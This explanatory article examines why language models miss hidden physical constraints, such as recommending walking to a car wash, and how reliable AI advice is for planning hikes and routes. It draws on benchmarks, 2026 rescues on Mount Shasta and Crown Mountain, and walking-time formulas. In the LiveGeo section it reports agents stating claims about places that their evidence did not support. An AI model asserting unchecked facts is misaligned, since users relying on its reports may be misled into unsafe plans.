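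The ranking of models also depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity of ten models on CORE-100, but came tenth of 12 on SaliTrap with 14.4%. GPT-5.4 came ninth on CORE-100 and fourth on SaliTrap. In CORE-100, the model chooses between two options, which may itself lead it to compare them. In SaliTrap, the model is asked for a plan and has to raise any objection unprompted. People who want help with a walk ask for a route more often than they ask whether the route is possible, so their requests are often like those in SaliTrap.

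### Why models say walk

The models seem to have the physical knowledge they need. When Li and colleagues added a clause stating the prerequisite, such as that the couch is far too heavy to carry, all ten models chose the right action at least 95% of the time, with Llama 4 Scout rising from 80% to 97%. That clause should have been of limited use if the models did not know what follows from it. When Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 95% of the runs without instructions. The question partly gives the answer away, but a model without the knowledge could not have used the hint. In Opper's test, the same model wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, and then chose walking.

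Another explanation is that the question is unclear. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* quotes a social media user who called it a "stupid and unclear example", and the IBM scientist Marina Danilevsky, who says such challenges test whether a model can work out what the user intends. The car could already be at the car wash, or the owner might want to walk over first to check the queue. More than a quarter of the people in Rapidata's survey said walk. The car-wash scenario may also have failed Li and colleagues' own checks, since its identifier in their earlier benchmark is on the list of scenarios dropped from CORE-100 for failing human validation twice.

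Ambiguity probably explains some of the answers, but not most of them. Answers that recommend walking rarely cite any of these readings as the reason and usually cite time, fuel and exercise. When the prompt placed the car in the driveway, ruling out that it was already at the car wash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still recommended walking in 70% of runs and Qwen3-8B in at least 85%. The other presence scenarios in CORE-100 are also hard for several models, although nearly all the human raters agreed on the answers.

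The remaining explanation, that the models have the knowledge but a prominent cue outweighs it, fits the evidence best. It explains why the preference for walking fades as distance increases, why scores are better when cues are weaker, and why some answers mention the constraint but don't follow it.

The July study also provides preliminary evidence from inside a model. Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In 15 of 22 runs, the oracle read "walk" from Qwen3-8B's activations just before the model stated its choice, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. It read "walk" in five of the six runs in which the model then chose driving, which suggests that walking is the default and that reasoning occasionally overrides it. The sample is very small, and the oracle's accuracy depended heavily on how the question was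 worded. When Jo tested it on activations that included the stated answer "walk", it identified the answer in 11 of 16 runs when asked to choose between walking and driving, but in only 2 of 16 when asked what answer the model would give.

### Newer models and a famous question

The car-wash question became so well known that a model may now answer it correctly from memory. A discussion of it on the forum Hacker News drew 943 comments, and Danilevsky says in the IBM article that people can no longer use the example because models have learned it.

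That was premature. In a later Opper poll of 35 models, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 said walk, including Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 12 said drive, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Claude Opus 4.8 said drive in another Opper poll. *I Want to Wash My Car* also shows the effect of the question's fame, because Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which searches the web, identified it as the "car wash test" and answered correctly.

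Single answers like these are unreliable. GPT-5.4's answer was "walk" in the poll of 35 models and "drive" in a separate Opper session. Grok-4 was right ten times out of ten in February, but its answer in the larger poll was "walk".

Models may have memorised the answer to the well-known car-wash question, which makes a right answer less informative, but a wrong answer is still a failure. Paired questions help, because a model that has memorised "drive" will get the gift-card version wrong. Less familiar errands also help. The tyre question in CORE-100 has the same structure as the car-wash question, and models still often missed its constraint in July 2026, five months after the original post.

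No published study appears to have given such pairs to the leading models of late 2026. The closest is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. The researchers tested 18 models, 16 of which came out after the questions were written. The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their average chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each was 85.8%.

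If errors were equally likely on every question, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The higher figure means that the errors were concentrated in certain questions, which the models got wrong repeatedly. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues included only 16 questions on common sense about the physical world, so the result is encouraging for simple questions in general but is weak evidence about hidden physical constraints. Their variants also preserve the logic of the original question, which a test of selectivity has to change.

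## Planning real journeys with language models

Many people rely on information from language models about terrain, distance and physical effort, although Premise 4 is that this information is unreliable. *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the share of visitors to Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming who say they use AI for travel information recently rose from zero to 26%. Whether relying on a model is reckless depends on where it gets its figures and how much harm a wrong figure can do.

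### Memory, map or routing service

If a walker asks about the hill walk and names only the car park and the summit, a model without tools has to recall or infer the distance and the climb, then convert them into hours. Nothing outside the model corrects an error at any of these steps, and elevation errors like GPT-4o's in Austria could change the estimate by 49 minutes. The training data also has a cutoff date, so it can't include a bridge collapse from last week.

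If the walker supplies a map or a list of elevations, the model can use those figures instead of recalling the terrain. It still has to pick out the right figures, avoid mixing feet and metres, and do the arithmetic. It could pick out the wrong figure by, for example, attaching a contour label to the wrong line.

A program can catch some of these errors. In *Constraint-aware path planning from natural language instructions using large language models*, Shim and Wei (2026) gave models the coordinates of several cities and a table of the distances between them, and asked for the shortest tour. They checked each tour against conditions such as visiting every city once. If a tour broke a condition, they told the model which one and had it try again. These checks can't detect unsuitable data. The distances were straight lines, so a tour that crossed a lake could still pass every check.

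A model can also call a routing service, which is software that finds routes through a mapped network of roads and paths. The model then needs very little geographic knowledge itself, but it still has to call the service, select the right hut if several share a name, request a walking route instead of a driving one, pass on any special conditions, and interpret the result correctly. The service's data may also be wrong, and neither the service nor the model can account for the walker's fitness unless someone provides that information.

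### The rescue on Mount Shasta

At the end of August 2026, three novice hikers used Google's Gemini, YouTube and a smartphone app to plan a climb of Mount Shasta, a 4,322 m volcano in northern California. Fox Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways* gives the fullest timeline, based on a Forest Service account.

The three left their camp at 3 a.m. on Sunday 30 August with enough food and water for an eight-hour climb. At 1 p.m. they were at about 3,350 m and debated turning back. Two hours later they met two other groups. One advised them to turn back, and the other encouraged them to go on. They reached the summit at 7 p.m. The local sheriff's office advises climbers to turn back if they haven't reached the top by noon, according to ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026).

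On the way down, the phone they were using for navigation died. One of them fell and injured a knee, and they strayed into a steep canyon, where they spent the night without enough food, water or warm clothing. Rangers reached them at 9:30 the next morning. Strong winds prevented a helicopter from lifting them out, so they walked down.

Nobody appears to have published the conversation with Gemini, so its advice is known only second-hand. According to the sheriff's office, Gemini advised bringing far less food and water than the group needed. Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026) reports that the climbers also told rangers it recommended simple carbohydrates over fats because fats "take too long to digest".

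The source of the eight-hour estimate is less clear. Complex, an entertainment site, says Gemini reportedly estimated an eight-hour ascent, but the sheriff's statement refers only to "their planned 8 hour ascent". If the hikers supplied the figure, Gemini may have given reasonable packing advice for the wrong length of day. Good advice would still have included food for the descent and extra in case the climb took longer.

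The eight-hour estimate was also not absurd. The camp was at about 2,560 m, so the climb to the summit was about 1,760 m. The U.S. Forest Service says most routes on the mountain are roughly 6.5 miles (10.5 km) long. If the hikers' route, Clear Creek, is no longer than that, Naismith's rule gives at most about five hours from the camp, but they took 16 hours. The rule is meant for fit walkers on ordinary hills, so it is a poor guide for novices on a high volcano with no marked trail to the top. A model that applied it perfectly would have misled them more than the eight-hour figure did.

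The hikers had much better information by 1 p.m. They had done 45% of the climb in ten hours, and they could have worked out without a model that at that pace they would reach the summit after 1 a.m. They said afterwards, "We relied too much on AI rather than our own critical thinking." Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, told Jefferson Public Radio that Gemini's advice "wasn't terrible information" and that the group had made bad decisions on the mountain.

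### Other cases from 2026

A rescue in Canada attracted even more attention, but the evidence against the model is weaker. In early October 2026, a helicopter crew rescued a 16-year-old from a ledge on the Widowmaker Arete, a climbing route on Crown Mountain near Vancouver. Early reports blamed Anthropic's Claude. Haro (2026) wrote in *Teenager Rescued After Using Claude AI to Plot Route* that Claude had sent the boy down Crown Pass, up the Crater Slabs, through Crown Couloir and then far off course.

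The boy disputed this within days. Haro (2026) reports in *Teen Hiker Rescued in British Columbia Says AI Isn't to Blame* that he said he had spent three days planning with Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails, had used Claude mostly to decide what to pack, and had accidentally turned onto an unmarked route. If his account is correct, the accident isn't evidence about Claude's knowledge of the mountain.

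Tangermann (2026), in *Teenage AI Meat Proxy Stranded on "Widowmaker" Mountain After Following AI Instructions*, quotes the rescue manager Paul Markey as saying that "Claude has never been in that specific area" and has never been outdoors. This states premise 2 informally. But a source can be useful without any experience of the route, as a paper map is, and the Forest Service recommends carrying one. Its usefulness depends on whether the information is right and whether the walker can check it.

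In an earlier case near Vancouver, two hikers who had planned their trip with ChatGPT and Google Maps ran into spring snow while wearing flat-soled sneakers, according to Futurism's *Wrong Trail*. It is unclear from the article whether they had asked ChatGPT about snow.

Two incidents on Mount Shasta that didn't lead to a rescue are more informative, because rangers could check the AI's output against conditions on the ground. A woman who camped in a prohibited area told rangers that, according to ChatGPT, camping was allowed there. A man at a trailhead had an AI-generated map that put prominent features on the wrong side of a nearby mountain. If the woman reported ChatGPT's answer accurately, both are factual errors that checking with a ranger station or an ordinary map would have corrected.

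### Why rescues are a poor measure

The Shasta rescue is evidence that relying on a chatbot can contribute to harm. It can't show how often chatbots are wrong, because nobody counts the people who got a good answer and returned safely. A rescue also combines the effects of the model's answer, the hikers' questions and what they did on the day.

People got into trouble on the same route before AI was involved. In August 2025 the Miami Herald (2025) reported the sixth call for help in two weeks on the Clear Creek route. Two people died on the route that year, and the most common causes of incidents on the mountain were slips, trips and falls, according to the U.S. Forest Service (2025). Meyers says 2026 was the first year he saw incidents involving AI.

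Meyers's office handles about a dozen rescues a year, and 2026 looked like an average year. If 26% of Shasta's visitors used AI, as at Grand Teton, and it made no difference to their safety, about three of a dozen rescued parties would have used it. By early September, rangers knew of one. But rangers may hear about AI use only if somebody volunteers it, and the Grand Teton figure covers any "travel information", including motels, so a single rescue is compatible with AI raising the risk, lowering it or leaving it unchanged.

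Statewide totals don't help much either. Peterson reports that Wyoming's search and rescue teams had received 312 calls less than ten months into 2026, compared with 466 in all of 2025 and 377 in all of 2024.

### Tests of agents with map tools

Systematic tests give every model the same requests and check every answer. The tested models work as agents, which means they can take several steps and call tools.

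For *MobilityBench*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 100,000 real requests from users of Amap, a Chinese map service, and tested agents on 7,098 of them. Users asked, for example, for the distance between two cities or a driving route that avoids tolls. The researchers recorded the map service's responses beforehand so that changes in traffic wouldn't affect the comparison between models.

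Gemini 3 Pro did best, meeting every requirement in 69.1% of requests. It completed an answer for 84.4%, so nearly one in five of its completed answers broke at least one requirement. Almost 99% of its tool calls had the correct form, but on average it called only 75% of the tools a request needed. Claude Opus 4.5 called 84% of the needed tools and still met the requirements of only 62% of requests, so skipped tools don't fully explain the failures. Agents struggled most when users stated preferences, such as less walking or a route through a particular place. Walkers often have such preferences. Song and colleagues had removed ambiguous requests, so real users would probably see more failures.

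The other test, *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is harder. It gave nine models tools for finding places, routes, traffic, weather and local events in six cities. A typical mobility task is to stop somewhere for 20 minutes and still reach the final destination within 65 minutes. Other tasks require plans that last several days or involve safety, such as finding late-night lodging with a safe way to reach it. *LiveGeo* also includes a version of 149 tasks in which conditions change while the agent is working, such as when a road becomes congested. The table shows success rates for some of the models and the average for all nine.

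| | Mobility | Safety | Multi-day plans | 149 tasks, nothing changes | Same tasks, conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.4% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 18.1% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 30.3% | 10.7% | 1.3% | 22.8% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.3% | 17.4% | 1.3% | 21.5% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 19.4% | 17.4% | 8.7% | 26.2% | 14.1% |
| Average of nine | 22.0% | 12.9% | 3.4% | 19.1% | 5.7% |

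Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best overall score on LiveGeo's tasks without changes, at only 27.8%. Scores are lower than in MobilityBench partly because each task combines more conditions. LiveGeo can also require the agent to have looked up evidence for its decision, so a lucky guess may fail. The test took place in cities and did not include the GPT-6 models or Claude Fable 5.2. Still, the agents usually failed even with accurate maps and timetables available, so giving a model a map is not enough to make its plan reliable.

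### When models check, and when they admit doubt

In the tasks with changing conditions, the agents made 72% to 95% of their queries in the first third of the available time. After a change that mattered, they checked what had changed in only about a fifth of runs.

Checking more often would solve only part of the problem. When Zhou and colleagues told three of the models about every relevant change, the models' average success rate was 16.3%, compared with 7.2% when they had to discover the changes themselves and 21.9% when nothing changed. Among runs where the agent had seen every relevant change, only 43% ended in a correct decision. In another 36%, the agent reported the changes correctly but still decided wrongly, much as some models mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash and then recommended walking.

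The evidence on whether models express uncertainty about a place is less direct. In tasks without changes, the most common type of failure, at 37%, was a claim about a place that the agent's evidence did not support. For example, an agent might say that a café takes bookings without having checked. An agent that has a search tool and makes such a claim is not expressing uncertainty when it should. Language models classified the failures, so the exact share is uncertain.

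No published test appears to measure whether chatbots warn walkers when they are unsure about a particular path. Researchers could ask a chatbot for the lengths of a mix of real minor paths and invented ones, and count how often it gives a figure for an invented path.

### Routes that take account of slope

The shortest route is often wrong for people who have trouble with hills. The New York dataset *Gridnberg* uses elevation data to account for this. Its software scores every stretch of pavement, starting with its length in metres, and looks for the route with the lowest total. Slopes of up to 5% add nothing, slopes between 5% and 8.33% add a moderate penalty, and steeper slopes add a much larger one. Penalties are higher uphill than downhill. One setting is for comfort, and another, for people with limited mobility, has far heavier penalties.

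Suppose the direct route to a shop goes 100 m up a 15% slope, 100 m down the other side and 100 m along level ground. On the comfort setting, the climb counts as 327 m of level walking and the descent as 160 m, for a total of 587 m. The software would therefore choose a level detour of 400 m.

On Staten Island, the slope-aware route is about 97 m longer than the shortest one but climbs 43 m instead of 61 m. By Naismith's rule, the extra distance takes about 70 seconds and the smaller climb saves about 110. The rule is much too crude for a 40-second difference to be meaningful, but the gentler route probably takes no longer. A language model given only the two distances would have no basis for recommending the gentler route.

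The penalties are choices, not measurements of effort. For example, they treat a 15% descent as harder than level ground, although Minetti and colleagues' figures suggest that it takes less energy. The software also averages the slope over each stretch, so it can miss a short steep section that could leave somebody in a wheelchair stuck. Errors in the elevation data also affect its routes. It chose a route 2.3% longer to avoid the implausible slope in Morningside Heights. A chatbot that relied on this result would send people round a slope that may not exist, with no obvious sign of a problem for the chatbot or the user to detect.

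### How much error a plan can bear

An estimate is good enough if a realistic error would not change the decision. If one town is 30 km away and another 80 km, a model will put them in the right order as long as neither distance is off by more than 45%. GPT-4's average errors for large cities were already well below 45% in 2023. Finding the start of a path takes far more precision, because an error of a few hundred metres can put a walker on the wrong side of a river.

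For a walk against the clock, let T be the estimated time and A the time available. The walk can overrun its estimate by a fraction

m = (A − T) / T

before the walker is late. The table uses Naismith's 3 h 54 min for the hill walk and assumes that it gets dark at 4:15 p.m. in November and 9:30 p.m. in June.

| Plan | Time available | Estimated time | Margin m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill walk, leaving at 2 p.m. in June | 7 h 30 min | 3 h 54 min | 92% |
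| Hill walk, leaving at 11:30 a.m. in November | 4 h 45 min | 3 h 54 min | 22% |
| Mount Shasta, leaving at 3 a.m. to reach the summit by noon | 9 h | 8 h | 13% |
| Hill walk, leaving at 2 p.m. in November | 2 h 15 min | 3 h 54 min | −42% |

A rough estimate is enough for the two walks that start at 2 p.m., because even a large error would not change the advice to go in June and stay at home in November. Someone could reasonably rely on a model's answer to either question if the model had roughly the right distance and climb.

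The other two plans leave much less room for error. The walking-time formulas had an average error of about 15% on whole routes. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, about one walk in eight would overrun a margin of 22%, and about one in four would overrun a margin of 13%. The risk is greater for novices at high altitude, since the three on Mount Shasta took twice as long as estimated. A routing service with perfect maps would not have improved that estimate much, because most of the uncertainty was about the climbers.

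Underestimating how long a walk will take is also more dangerous than overestimating it, because the walker may have to come down in the dark. If the estimate is too high, they get back early or miss a walk they could have done. When a plan leaves little spare time, a model should therefore give the slow end of the range and a turnaround time, at which the walker heads back however close the summit is.

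For the November walk, Tobler's function gives 1 h 25 min for the descent. Doubling that for safety gives 2 h 50 min, so the walker has to turn round by 1:25 p.m. to be down before dark. This turnaround time doesn't depend on the estimate for the climb. The climb should take about two hours, so somebody who starts at 11:30 a.m. would probably have to turn round just below the top and would do better to start at 11.
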